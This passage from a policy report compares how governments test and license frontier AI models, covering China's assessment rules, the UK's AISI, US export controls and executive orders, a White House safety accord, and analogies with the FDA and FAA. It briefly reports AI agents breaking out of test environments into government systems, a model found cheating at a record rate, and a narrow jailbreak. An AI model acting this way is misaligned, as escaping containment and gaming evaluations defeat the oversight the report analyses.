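The provider writes at least 2,000 test questions that cover all 31 risks. People then check the model's answers to a random sample of at least 1,000 questions, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. On separate sets of questions, the model must refuse at least 95% of those it should not answer and no more than 5% of those it should answer. The provider's staff also inspect at least 4,000 randomly chosen items of training data, and at least 96% must be acceptable. A national standard on the same subject took effect in November 2025.

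These are clear pass marks, which the EU and US laws lack. But they measure ordinary performance and would be far too lenient for rare, severe dangers. A model could give 100 unacceptable answers in 1,000 and still pass, which might be tolerable for minor factual errors but not for instructions on making a pathogen. The 31 risks also barely cover the abilities that most concern Western reviewers, such as carrying out a cyberattack unaided or deceiving overseers.

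China's regulator had registered 302 services by the end of 2024 and 346 by the end of March 2025, and has added more since. Chinese officials have therefore processed many more AI products than any Western testing body, though many are applications from ordinary companies, not frontier models. The public can see which services are registered but not how they performed in the tests, so outsiders cannot tell how strict the process is or how often officials reject a service. The rules focus on services offered to the public, so they are less suited to controlling a model whose weights anyone can download.

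### United Kingdom: expert testers without legal powers

AISI is one of the most capable official testing bodies in the world, but it has no statutory right to examine a model. It can test a published model as any other user can, but it has no power to demand early access, internal documents or more time, or to delay a launch.

*Guardrails for growth* (18 November 2026), from the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, sets out ten gaps in the UK's approach to AI safety. The second is the "lack of statutory powers for model access". Others concern independent verification of developers' safety claims, safety evidence before release, mandatory incident reporting and a "power to stop". The committee also considers controls on internal use and stronger safeguards for irreversible releases.

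The committee warns that the most capable models are advancing faster than people's ability to manage the risks. It mentions recent incidents in which AI agents broke out of test environments and got into government systems. These incidents are better evidence for oversight of what companies do internally than for tests before release, because the harm did not depend on the public having access to the models.

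Some gaps in the committee's list would be much harder to fill than others. A statutory right of access would mostly guarantee AISI the access that cooperative companies already give it, and would matter most when a company refused. A power to stop a release would be a much larger change, because someone would have to decide how much risk is acceptable and defend that decision against a developer's objections.

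The report has no legal force. Governments normally respond to such reports within two months, so a response would be expected by mid-January 2027. Ministers have said since 2024 that they intend to legislate for the most powerful models, but they had not introduced a bill by late September 2026, according to technology consultant Heaton (2026) in *Parliament says UK AI rules are not fit for purpose*.

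Another parliamentary committee had called for legislation in September. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) found the law "patchy and confused", with no single body to coordinate regulation. The report focuses mainly on discrimination, privacy and people's ability to get redress. A regulator set up to deal with those harms might have little expertise in frontier models, and AISI could still lack a right of access even if the government accepted the committee's advice.

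Legal duties do not reliably indicate how much testing takes place. The UK's AISI had no statutory power when it tested Claude Mythos Preview with simulated network attacks. In Illinois, an auditor could complete the required audit without running any tests.

### The laws compared

The table shows the position in early December 2026. The Illinois entries follow the engrossed bill.

| Law or body | Who is covered | Required before release | Who tests or audits | Who sees the result | Can an authority stop the release? |
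|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Developers of models with systemic risk, presumed above 10^25 operations | Evaluation and risk assessment; outside tests for signatories, with two exceptions | The developer and evaluators it chooses; the Commission can appoint its own | AI Office; sometimes a public summary | No approval needed, but the Commission can restrict or withdraw a model |
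| California SB 53 | Frontier developers above 10^26 operations; most duties only above $500 million revenue | Published framework; transparency report by launch day | The developer; outsiders optional | Public; some confidential reports to the state | No |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | As in California | As in California, plus an ownership filing | The developer; outsiders optional | Public; some confidential reports to the state | Not on safety grounds |
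| Illinois SB 315, audits from 2028 | As in California | As in New York; the annual audit is not tied to a release | The developer tests; an outside auditor checks compliance | Public and state officials, with redactions | Not on safety grounds |
| California SB 813 | Auditors that seek IVO status | Nothing | Approved IVOs, if a company hires one | State and legislature see IVOs' methods | No |
| Connecticut pilot | Companies that volunteer | Nothing | Up to five approved IVOs | A company can use the result in court | No |
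| China's Interim Measures | Public generative AI services that could influence opinion | Security assessment and filing | The provider or a firm it hires; officials can also test | Regulators; the public sees only the list of services | Yes |
| UK (AISI) | Developers that agree | Nothing | AISI, by agreement | The developer and AISI; some results are public | No |

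## How does the US government test models without a licensing law?

The US government tests frontier models with their developers' consent. No federal statute requires developers to get permission before releasing a model. In June 2026 the government nevertheless used export-control law to make Anthropic withdraw two models. It also got OpenAI to delay the full launch of one of its models, by request alone as far as the public record shows.

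### Testing by agreement

CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, has had agreements since 2024 to evaluate models from OpenAI and Anthropic before and after release. On 5 May 2026 the department announced agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. It had renegotiated the two older agreements to fit the administration's AI Action Plan, as Tillipman recounts in *‘Voluntary’ Until the Government Is Your Customer* (2026). Under these agreements, CAISI can warn a developer about a model, but the developer still decides whether to release it.

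Developers had reasons to cooperate even before the government pressured them over a particular model. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reported in May that the companies saw a need to work with the government to avoid "more draconian steps". They also wanted to get AI tools more quickly to the people who defend computer systems.

### The June executive order

On 2 June, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). Section 3 gave officials 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring how capable a model is at cyberattacks and to set the threshold at which it becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides whether a model has crossed that threshold. The process does not cover biological weapons or the risk of a model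 escaping human control.

Officials also had to design a voluntary framework with developers. Under it, a developer can ask whether a model it is still building will be covered. If so, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before the model's planned release to "other trusted partners" and help choose those partners.

The law firm King & Spalding describes the 30 days as a period before public release, but according to the order's wording, they come before the release to trusted partners. The order doesn't limit how long the partners can have the model before the public does. If a developer gave the government the full 30 days and then gave partners 12 days of early access, the public would get the model 42 days after the government did.

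The May draft allowed up to 90 days. The White House invited technology executives to a signing ceremony but cancelled it hours beforehand, reportedly after calls from David Sacks, its former AI adviser, and other technology leaders. According to Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026), Sacks secured the shorter period and kept the framework voluntary, although others wanted it to be mandatory. In a post quoted in NewsBusters' *Sacks Sets Record Straight*, he argued that developers could comply with a 30-day period without delaying releases. That is possible if the government tests a model while the developer finishes its own checks, but officials might then be testing an early checkpoint.

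The order states that nothing in Section 3 authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Just Security, a legal publication, points out that the administration could not lawfully have created one anyway without existing statutory authority or a new law. The statement applies only to Section 3. Another section preserves whatever authority other laws give government departments, and the Commerce Department used such authority ten days later.

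### Anthropic withdraws two models

On 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend all access to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 by foreign nationals. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees, because export law can treat sharing technology with them as an export. To make sure it complied, Anthropic disabled both models for every customer, presumably because it couldn't quickly check its users' nationalities. Its other models stayed available.

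HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5* reports that the Commerce Department's letter to Anthropic cited a power in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 to place interim controls on emerging and foundational technologies. Anthropic would need an individual export licence before sharing either model with any foreign national. The department has often sent similar private letters to companies that export chip technology to China, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* calls this letter's breadth unprecedented because earlier ones concerned particular buyers.

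The government did not publish its reasons. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic said it believed officials had learned of a jailbreak for Fable 5. As Anthropic understood it, the method was essentially to ask the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. In the demonstration Anthropic reviewed, the model found a few minor, known vulnerabilities that other public models could also find.

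Before the launch, the US government, the UK's AISI, private organizations and Anthropic's own teams had spent thousands of hours trying to break the safeguards. Nobody had found a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of hacking abilities. Anthropic had expected narrower jailbreaks and argued that if the whole industry recalled models whenever one was found, nearly all new releases would stop.

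If Anthropic's description is complete, the order was out of proportion to the danger. But Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the danger, and the government may have had classified evidence that it did not share. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block an unsafe release. It objected that this order did not come from a transparent statutory process based on technical facts.

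The government relaxed the order in two steps. By 27 June it had allowed Anthropic to release Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners", according to a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that Fortune (2026) reports. DW describes these partners as a small group of American cybersecurity firms. On 30 June Lutnick wrote that Anthropic no longer needed a licence for either model, and Fable 5 was available again worldwide the next day.

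In exchange, Anthropic agreed to detect and address security risks proactively and to cooperate with the government. Lutnick said officials had spent the two weeks ensuring Fable's "alignment" with US interests (Bove, 2026). Neither side published a test from before and after the changes, so it is unclear whether the model became safer. It is also unclear whether a court would have upheld such a broad order, because the matter ended in negotiation.

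### OpenAI limits the launch of GPT-5.6

OpenAI had planned to open GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June, while Anthropic's models were still under export controls. At the government's request, OpenAI instead announced a limited preview for a small group of partners. Sam Altman called this "bad news" and said OpenAI was working with the government to make the model generally available as fast as possible.

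RANE (2026), a risk-analysis firm, describes the partners as organizations that the federal government had vetted. In its announcement, OpenAI said only that it had told the government about their participation. The company added that government control over early access should not become the "long-term default". On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch.

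There is no public sign of a legal order in this case. OpenAI could apparently have refused the government's request, but it had just seen what happened to Anthropic. The request delayed the full launch by about two weeks, whereas METR's finding that the model cheated at a record rate had no visible effect. The government has not published its results, so outsiders cannot tell whether officials had found a danger or only wanted more time.

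### Does this amount to licensing?

Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a centre-left think tank, argues that the US government's arrangement for testing models is a "de facto" licensing system. He made the argument in August in the think tank's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, and again in October in *The Many Open Questions*, published by the legal site Lawfare (Conner, 2026). He accepts that no single step created a licence, but argues that together the steps let the administration decide what standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can use it.

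Conner sees the action against Anthropic as an implicit threat to every later model, and OpenAI's compliance two weeks later as evidence that the threat worked. He is particularly worried about secrecy, because a president could hold back one company's model while approving a competitor's, or give one political party early access before an election, without the public finding out. He does not claim that either has happened.

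The argument also has support from the other side of politics. On 26 June, the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) described the order as creating an involuntary approval system in practice. Axios used the phrase "shadow AI policy" for the administration's case-by-case interventions without clear rules.

The best reply to Conner is that a licensing law would make it illegal to release any covered model without permission, and the US has no such law. A developer can ignore the voluntary framework without breaking any rule. Officials who want to stop a release must find authority in another statute, and the developer can challenge them in court. Conner's evidence also comes mainly from two cases in a single month, and both ended within three weeks.

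| Government action | Basis | What a developer risked by refusing |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI's testing agreements | Consent | No penalty; CAISI could still test the public version |
| The June order's framework | Consent | No penalty under the order, but possibly an export order or lost government business |
| The 12 June letter to Anthropic | Export-control law | Penalties under that law |
| The request to OpenAI | No known legal order | Unclear, but Anthropic's case was a recent warning |

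The reply is right about the law, but developers still face pressure to consult the government. For 18 days Anthropic did need a licence, though only to export two named models. The government could send another developer a similar letter without notice, so a cautious company has good reason to ask officials before it launches a model. "Licensing in practice" is therefore a fair description of how developers had to behave that June. A developer releasing a covered model without consulting the government and suffering no consequences would be better evidence about the system as a whole.

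Government contracts could also add to the pressure. Tillipman notes that all the main developers want more federal business and had watched Anthropic's contract dispute lead to a "supply chain risk" designation and a government-wide order to stop using the company's technology. A court had temporarily blocked both measures by June, but other developers had already seen that defying the government could lead to them.

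Tillipman expects agencies to start by giving bidders a better rating if their models have gone through the government's evaluation. Agencies could later make evaluation a condition of winning the contract. This would resemble the history of FedRAMP, the federal security programme for cloud services, which began as guidance and became a practical requirement for selling to the government before Congress wrote it into law. Contractors could pass similar conditions on to their suppliers, so even a developer with no federal contract might have to comply. Tillipman made this forecast before officials had finished the framework, but it describes how testing could become compulsory without a formal licence.

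### What the secret framework leaves unknown

The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but declined to publish it. It was still unpublished in mid-October, when Conner's Lawfare article appeared. In November, The Information reported that the administration was still refusing to release information about it (*Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, 2026).

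In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, De Mooy (2026), an AI policy consultant, identifies the main gaps:

- **Coverage.** The threshold is classified, so a developer cannot predict before training whether its model will cross it.
- **Time.** The order allows up to 30 days but does not explain what starts the clock, whether officials can extend the period or what happens when it ends.
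- **Early access.** About 100 organizations had access by August, and nobody had published the criteria for choosing them.
- **Appeals.** There is no known way for a developer to contest a decision or even to get written reasons for it.
- **Reporting.** The public does not know how many models the government will review or whether it will disclose the outcomes.

Conner asks whether the framework prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The UK's AISI depends on agreements with the same American companies, so such a restriction could stop it from testing a model before release even if the developer wanted its help.

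Some secrecy is justified. Tillipman accepts that developers would quickly learn to game a benchmark if they could see its prompts and scoring rules. But the government could keep these classified and still publish the threshold in general terms. De Mooy points out that export rules have done this for decades, for example by publishing the encryption key length that triggers controls while keeping the government's methods secret. A threshold for hacking ability would be harder to write, because hacking ability is harder to express as a single number.

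### Who do the government's testers answer to?

The June order weakened CAISI's position. The NSA director decides which models the order covers, while CAISI's parent agency, NIST, only has to be consulted about the process. The Commerce Department declined to answer Axios's questions about CAISI's lack of a role. About a week after the signing, the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while they implemented the order. CAISI continued testing internally.

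The centre has since been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. The new name uses "Super Intelligence", Trump's preferred term for AI, which he ordered federal agencies to adopt on 29 September.

Citing unnamed sources, the Associated Press wrote on 8 November that CAISSI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office (PBS News' *AP sources*, 2026). It added that the arrangement had raised concerns about the centre's independence.

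The report is not evidence that anyone changed a test result, and some contact with the White House is unsurprising because CAISI belongs to the executive branch. But informal reporting leaves few records of who asked for what, and the public could not easily spot interference if the centre was not publishing its assessments. If the White House wants a company to launch a model, or is in a dispute with that company, the testers may come under pressure to describe a result more or less favourably.

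Critics had already questioned CAISI's independence from industry. In May, Hatheway warned in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (2026) that giving reviews to intelligence officials under strong industry influence would be no better than relying on company executives. By November, the centre's staff may have had to worry about displeasing both the White House and developers, who can withdraw their consent.

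### The White House accord

On 29 September Trump and six executives signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The executives were Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Microsoft, which has a testing agreement with CAISI, did not sign.

As Mascellino explains in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026), the companies made four commitments:

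1. Internal controls will monitor models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, including cyber, biological and chemical risks. The controls should also keep models from hacking or entering technical systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team will check that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator will assess whether the controls work.
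4. An independent committee of the board will oversee this work and receive the auditors' reports.

The accord covers more dangers than the June order and applies during training as well as after release. That is useful because several signatories had disclosed incidents in which models got out of test environments. But the external auditor assesses the company's controls and does not have to test each new model before release.

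The accord imposes no new legal requirements or clear penalties. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. But the signatories accepted that it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. A company could already make the auditor commitment enforceable by including it in the safety framework it publishes under California's SB 53.

In early October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to help the government coordinate with companies and others, according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force* (2026). Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. The task force met the signatories on 3 December and agreed on the first deadlines, which Stan lists. The White House's December statement names SpaceX where the September report named xAI. Musk leads both companies,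 so SpaceX is not a seventh signatory.

| What each company should have | Due by |
|---|---|
| Its own staff team monitoring the safety of its models | End of 2026 |
| An outside auditor under contract | End of 2026 |
| A public plan and timetable for technical safety controls | End of 2026 |
| Minimum internal standards for those controls | End of January 2027 |
| A compliance review by independent board members (an aim only) | End of January 2027 |

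The last commitment is weakly worded. The White House statement, quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, says only that companies "will aim" to have the committee meet. The plans due in December must explain how companies will monitor models' alignment in "critical areas", but nobody has defined those areas, as Faisal notes in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (2026). Companies also have no deadline for putting the safeguards fully into practice.

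### What could an auditor certify?

The companies' deadline for hiring auditors is a month before their deadline for finishing the internal standards those auditors would naturally use. The board committee has to meet by that second deadline. Even the most basic audit that Brundage and colleagues describe takes weeks to a few months, so some committees will probably review compliance before they have an auditor's report.

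Once a company has written its standards, an auditor can check whether it follows them. Suppose a company promises that staff will investigate every serious alert about an AI agent within 24 hours. If the auditor examined a random sample of 60 alerts and found that staff met the deadline every time, it could report with 95% confidence that the failure rate during the period sampled was below about 5%. It could not certify from this sample that 24 hours is fast enough, because an agent might do serious damage in one hour. It would need separate tests to find out how many dangerous actions never triggered an alert.

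As with the Illinois audit, a clean report would not mean that a model is safe. It also would not help customers compare companies, because a company with a 24-hour rule and a company with a seven-day rule could both receive clean reports. A common standard would make the reports comparable, but it would also have to be strict enough to control the danger.

The accord does not define who qualifies as an auditor, what makes one independent or how to handle conflicts of interest. In *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026) warns that two developers could therefore meet the same commitment with assessments of very different rigour. Desai runs Schellman, a firm that sells AI assessments and would benefit from rules favouring accredited assessors, but the accord's terms would not clearly prevent a developer from hiring a firm that had helped design the controls it was assessing or that earned money by selling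 the developer's products.

Auditors can borrow some methods from existing work. Desai describes a new service that combines SOC 2, an established examination of companies' security and data controls, with quarterly technical tests of AI agents. Such tests could provide evidence about how particular agents behave, but the dangers an auditor could detect would depend on which tests were chosen. Until the signatories agree on a standard, the most defensible audit report would state which controls the auditor examined, for what period and against whose criteria, and what the company would not let the auditor see.

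## How does a panel's judgement differ from a licensing decision?

A panel gives advice, and whoever asked for it can ignore it. A licensing decision determines whether a company may lawfully release its product. Reviewers can estimate how dangerous a model is, but the regulator granting the licence also has to decide how much danger people should accept.

### Advice compared with a legal decision

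| | Advice from a panel | Licensing decision |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | Nobody has to follow it | Release without permission is illegal |
| Burden of proof | Often unclear; in practice, reviewers have to find a problem | The applicant has to show that its product meets the standard |
| Standard of evidence | Each member's own judgement | Laws or regulations set it for every applicant |
| Publicity | Depends on the terms of the review | The authority normally announces approvals, though some evidence stays confidential |
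| Appeal | None, since the advice binds nobody | The applicant can usually seek a hearing and then go to court |
| Liability | The company remains responsible for harm | The company usually remains responsible; the authority usually has some legal protection |
| Sanctions | Bad publicity at most | Fines, court orders, loss of the licence and sometimes prosecution |

US drug law is an example of licensing. A company may not market a new drug until the regulator, the FDA, approves it. The company has to supply "substantial evidence" from well-controlled studies that the drug works, along with evidence that it is safe. If the evidence is inconclusive, the drug stays off the market. The company can challenge a refusal in a federal appeals court. Approval does not generally stop injured patients from suing the maker of a brand-name drug.

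The burden of proof matters most when tests are inconclusive. METR could not establish an upper bound on Claude Mythos 5's ability to automate research, but Anthropic could still release the model. If a licence had required such a bound, the same results would have blocked the release. For uncertain cases, Anderljung and colleagues suggest that the developer could release the model but keep its weights from high-risk recipients and monitor it closely for a period such as 12 months. If no clear evidence of severe risk emerged, the restrictions could end.

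### Which part of the decision can experts settle?

Reviewers can agree on the facts, including what a model can do and how likely it is to cause harm, and still disagree about how much risk is acceptable, which is a question of values. Suppose they all agree that a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of enabling an attack that kills 5,000 people, an expected loss of five lives, and that it would speed up medical research enough to save 20 lives. One reviewer would release the model because it saves more lives on average. Another would refuse because the people at risk never consented, and because a single catastrophe seems worse to them than the same number of scattered deaths.

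These two people agree on all the facts. Further tests might change the 1 in 1,000 estimate, but a virologist has no special authority to decide how to weigh a catastrophe against medical progress. Experts can still inform that choice, for example by explaining whether doctors could contain an outbreak. Sexton writes that deeming a model safe is "an assessment, not a scientific fact". Anderljung and colleagues propose withholding a model if its developer cannot reduce severe risks "with sufficiently high confidence", but someone must still decide how much confidence is sufficient.

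Value judgements also affect how experts report their findings. Anthropic's biology experts could say how much Mythos Preview helped them, but choosing a median score of 2 as a warning sign also required Anthropic to judge whether a false alarm or a missed danger is worse.

Drug panels usually answer both kinds of question in a single vote. In *Difficulty With Binary Voting Among FDA Oncology Advisory Committee Members*, Greenberg, Hopen and colleagues (2025) read 990 statements in which members of the FDA's cancer-drug committee explained their votes. Only 9.3% of the statements expressed difficulty in choosing. Members expressed difficulty about 4% of the time when the FDA asked whether it should approve a drug, and about 9% of the time when it asked whether the drug's benefits outweighed its risks. These two questions seem almost equivalent, so the wording of a question to an AI panel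 could also matter.

The members' reasons suggest that they weighed patients' needs differently. Members cited an unmet medical need for 43% of the 35 difficult votes in favour of approval, compared with 17% of the 46 difficult votes against. They more often cited doubts about a company's data analysis when voting against. These groups are small, and members could give several reasons, but a single vote hides some of this disagreement. A panel reviewing an AI model could avoid this by estimating the risk separately from any recommendation about release.

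### How the FDA uses its advisory committees

The FDA can put a difficult decision to an advisory committee of outside experts and representatives of patients and consumers. *Temporary FDA Advisory Committee Members, Recommendations, and Agency Actions, 2017-2021* reports a median of 15 members per meeting, about half of them temporary. The FDA and the company present their analyses, members of the public can often comment, and the committee usually votes on questions the FDA has written. Daval, Teng and colleagues (2023) note in *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making* that the law requires open meetings except in unusual circumstances. The meetings can reveal trial results that would otherwise stay confidential.

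An advisory committee's vote does not bind the FDA. Under the federal rules in FindLaw's *Purpose of proceedings before an advisory committee*, the head of the FDA has "sole discretion" over what to do. The agency can also generally choose whether to consult a committee.

*Association Between Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committee Recommendations and Agency Actions* (Zhang et al., 2019) examined 376 voting meetings from 2008 to 2015. The FDA departed from the committee's recommendation 22% of the time, and in 75% of those cases it was more restrictive than the committee.

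The FDA was only slightly more likely to overrule a favourable recommendation than an unfavourable one. MedCity News' *FDA often goes against advisory committee recommendations when votes are divided* (2019) reports that the agency was more restrictive after 23% of favourable recommendations and less restrictive in 19% of cases, which must refer to unfavourable recommendations for the figures to fit together. The 75% makes the FDA look much more cautious than its advisers because favourable recommendations were much more common than unfavourable ones. The agency was also more likely to disagree with a committee that was divided.

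Daval and colleagues found fewer departures, 12% of 298 votes on drugs between 2010 and 2021. One reason is that they followed decisions until November 2022, so a drug that the FDA first rejected and later approved could count as agreement with a favourable vote. For new drugs, the result depends heavily on when one checks:

| Committee's vote on a new drug | FDA action matched the vote after one year | FDA action matched the vote by November 2022 |
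|---|---|---|
| For approval | 85% | 97% |
| Against approval | 88% | 67% |

A vote against a drug therefore often preceded a delay rather than a permanent refusal. Among drugs that the FDA eventually approved, the median wait was 74 days after a favourable vote and 700 days after an unfavourable one. Companies may have produced better evidence in the meantime, so a late approval does not necessarily mean that the FDA overruled its advisers. But the agency rarely asked a committee to consider any new evidence, and committees revisited an earlier vote at only eight meetings in the 12 years.

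The high rate of agreement is weak evidence that committees influence the FDA, because good data would persuade both. Forrest, Lodge and colleagues (2026), in *Factors influencing FDA drug approval decisions beyond clinical trial evidence*, found only one study designed to estimate the committees' influence. In that study, a drug was more likely to win approval if a larger share of the committee voted for it, after allowing for several other factors. Even this association may partly reflect evidence the study did not measure.

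### When the agency overrules or avoids its advisers

A licensing authority can receive clear scientific advice and still decide on other grounds. In 2016 a senior FDA official approved eteplirsen, a drug for a muscle-wasting disease, after a committee voted against it and over the objections of the agency's scientific reviewers. According to Forrest and colleagues, she cited concern that a rejection could threaten the manufacturer's finances. In 2021 the FDA approved aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug, although its committee had voted almost unanimously against it. A congressional inquiry later criticized inappropriate collaboration between the agency and the manufacturer.

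A panel's advice can also be doubtful. Fidler (2026), in *FDA panel endorses broader use of certain peptides*, reports that in July 2026 a committee narrowly recommended broader use of four peptides despite a lack of substantive evidence that they were safe and beneficial. A law that made panels' votes binding would turn such recommendations into decisions.

An agency that dislikes outside advice can ask for less of it. The share of FDA-approved drugs that went to an advisory committee fell from 55% in 2010 to 6% in 2021, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Future of Voting for FDA Advisory Committees*. Lawrence (2026) reports in *As controversial decisions mount, FDA shuns public advisory meetings* that the FDA held 38 committee meetings across all its products in 2024 and 14 in 2025. One company said it had spent millions of dollars preparing for a meeting that the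 FDA then cancelled.

In September 2025 the head of the FDA's drug centre, George Tidmarsh, said that votes on individual drugs were unnecessary. He argued that the agency was now publishing its rejection letters, which made the process just as transparent. Former FDA official Peter Lurie points out in KFF Health News' *Under Trump, FDA Seeks To Abandon Expert Reviews of New Drugs* that a letter explains a decision after it is made, while a meeting lets outsiders comment beforehand.

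The FDA disagreed with its advisory committees unusually often in 2025, although they held few votes. BioSpace's *FDA Went Against Adcomm Votes More, Held Fewer Meetings in 2025* cites a count by the investment bank Jefferies in which the agency went against three of seven votes, or 43%, compared with 16% from 2020 to 2024. This could be chance, since three or more disagreements in seven votes would occur about 9% of the time if the true rate were still 16%.

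The FDA has since resumed some committee meetings. On 30 September 2026 it called the committees a "cornerstone" of its process and began a national search for new members (FDA 2026). But three agency officials had told Lawrence that the White House now has to approve new members, a task career staff used to handle. An official AI panel would face the same danger if politicians could choose its members, or if the agency it advised could stop consulting it after an unwelcome opinion.

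The comparison with drugs has limits. A developer can update a model or give it new tools after review, whereas a pill's composition does not change after approval. A clinical trial measures a drug's effects on patients like those who will take it, but no trial can safely measure how often a model leads to a real biological attack. Patients accept a drug's risks for a possible benefit to themselves, while the victims of such an attack might never have used the model. AI reviewers also have to consider people who deliberately try to make the model dangerous.

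### What happened when a regulator delegated checks to Boeing

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has to certify a new type of aircraft before airlines can use it, but it authorizes some of the manufacturer's employees to carry out checks on its behalf. It certified the Boeing 737 MAX under this system. Two of the aircraft crashed within five months of each other, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, flight control software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a faulty sensor reading.

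The House Transportation Committee (2020) found repeated and serious failures by both Boeing and the FAA. According to its report, as quoted by Good Morning America, Boeing failed to classify MCAS as a "safety-critical system", which helped it avoid closer FAA scrutiny. Business Jet Traveler reports that one of Boeing's authorized representatives raised concerns within the company in 2016 but not with the FAA. Although Boeing and the FAA had followed the established certification process, the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of the MCAS software until after the first crash.

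The FAA did not always follow its own technical experts either. The House report describes managers overruling them "at the behest of Boeing", according to Axios' *House report says errors at Boeing and FAA led to 737 MAX* (2020). The committee's majority staff wrote the report, and the FAA's head had rejected the claim that the certification system was broken, though he accepted that it could improve.

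Delegation does not always fail. The Senate Commerce Committee cites FAA figures showing that US deaths per 100 million passengers fell by 95% in the 20 years before 2018, when manufacturers' employees already did much of the checking. Better engineering and training could account for much of that fall. Congress kept delegation after the crashes but tightened it in December 2020 with a law requiring the FAA to approve the employees who act for it.

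An AI developer that sets its own thresholds, runs its own tests and decides whether to release the model has more control than Boeing had. The lesson about withheld information therefore applies strongly to AI, because a reviewer cannot question a risk that the developer has left out or wrongly described as minor.

Aircraft regulators had powers and knowledge that AI regulators would lack. They could ground the 737 MAX after its second crash, whereas nobody can recall model weights that people have already downloaded. They also had decades of data on how aircraft fail. Crash investigators can usually identify an aircraft's role, but people investigating an attack might never learn that a model helped someone carry it out, so a licensing authority for AI would have fewer chances to learn from its mistakes.

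### How often would a blocking rule be right?

Even when a review is accurate, most of the models it blocks can be safe if dangerous ones are rare. Suppose an authority reviews 1,000 models, 2% of which are dangerous. Its review correctly identifies 90% of the safe models and 90% of the dangerous ones, and the authority blocks every model that the review identifies as dangerous.

| Decision | Dangerous | Safe | Total | Share that is dangerous |
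|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked | 18 | 98 | 116 | 15.5% |
| Passed | 2 | 882 | 884 | 0.23% |
| All models | 20 | 980 | 1,000 | 2% |

Only about 16% of the blocked models are dangerous, because 10% of the many safe models is more than 90% of the few dangerous ones. The review is still useful because it reduces the number of dangerous models released from 20 to 2. With 36 major releases a year, the authority would block about four models a year and miss a dangerous one about once every 14 years.

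Whether blocking is worthwhile depends on what each mistake costs. Let D be the cost of holding back a safe model, and H the net harm from releasing a dangerous one. An authority that wants to minimize the expected cost should block a model if the probability that it is dangerous is greater than

D / (D + H)

| Harm compared with the cost of delay | Block above this probability | Model that fails the review (15.5%) | Model that passes (0.23%) |
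|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 25% | Release | Release |
| 50 times | 2.0% | Block | Release |
| 1,000 times | 0.10% | Block | Block |

The authority should follow this review if releasing a dangerous model is between about five and 441 times as harmful as delaying a safe one. Below that range, the review is not accurate enough to justify blocking any model. Above it, the review is not accurate enough to justify releasing any, so the authority would need a better test or stronger safeguards.

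Suppose reviewers adopt a stricter cutoff that catches 99% of dangerous models but blocks 40% of safe ones. For every 1,000 models, it would catch about two more dangerous ones and block 294 more safe ones. That would be worthwhile only if releasing a dangerous model did more than about 163 times as much harm as delaying a safe one.

An appeal could correct some mistakes. If a second team with the same accuracy reviewed the 116 blocked models, and its errors were independent of the first team's, it would clear about 88 safe models and two dangerous ones. About 62% of the models still blocked would be dangerous. But if both teams relied on the same misleading test, the appeal would correct far fewer mistakes.

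These figures are invented, and nobody knows what share of frontier models is dangerous. Real models also vary in risk, and a developer could add safeguards to a blocked model and apply again. The formula is mainly useful for showing where values enter the decision, since whoever sets D and H must decide how much a death counts against a delayed benefit.

An authority may also weigh the two mistakes by how they affect its reputation. Some research that Forrest and colleagues reviewed suggests that the FDA is cautious because approving a harmful drug would damage its standing. People who die because a useful drug arrives late are harder to identify, so the agency may get less blame for their deaths. An AI licensing authority could become too cautious in the same way, since few people would know which discoveries a blocked model might have made possible.

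### The case for licensing

*Frontier AI Regulation*, which Anderljung and colleagues published in 2023, is an early and detailed case for considering licences. Its central argument is that a licence can prevent harm, whereas a fine might deter a company from breaking the rules but cannot undo a pandemic or retrieve stolen weights. Prevention matters because dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, safeguards can fail after release, and a model can spread beyond its developer's control.

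Anderljung and colleagues point out that governments already license other high-risk activities, such as flying aircraft, generating power and running banks. They would require a licence only for the riskiest AI activities, and only if other forms of regulation seemed inadequate. They thought licensing the models of 2023 could be too burdensome. Models have since become far more capable, so their judgement does not settle whether licensing is justified now.

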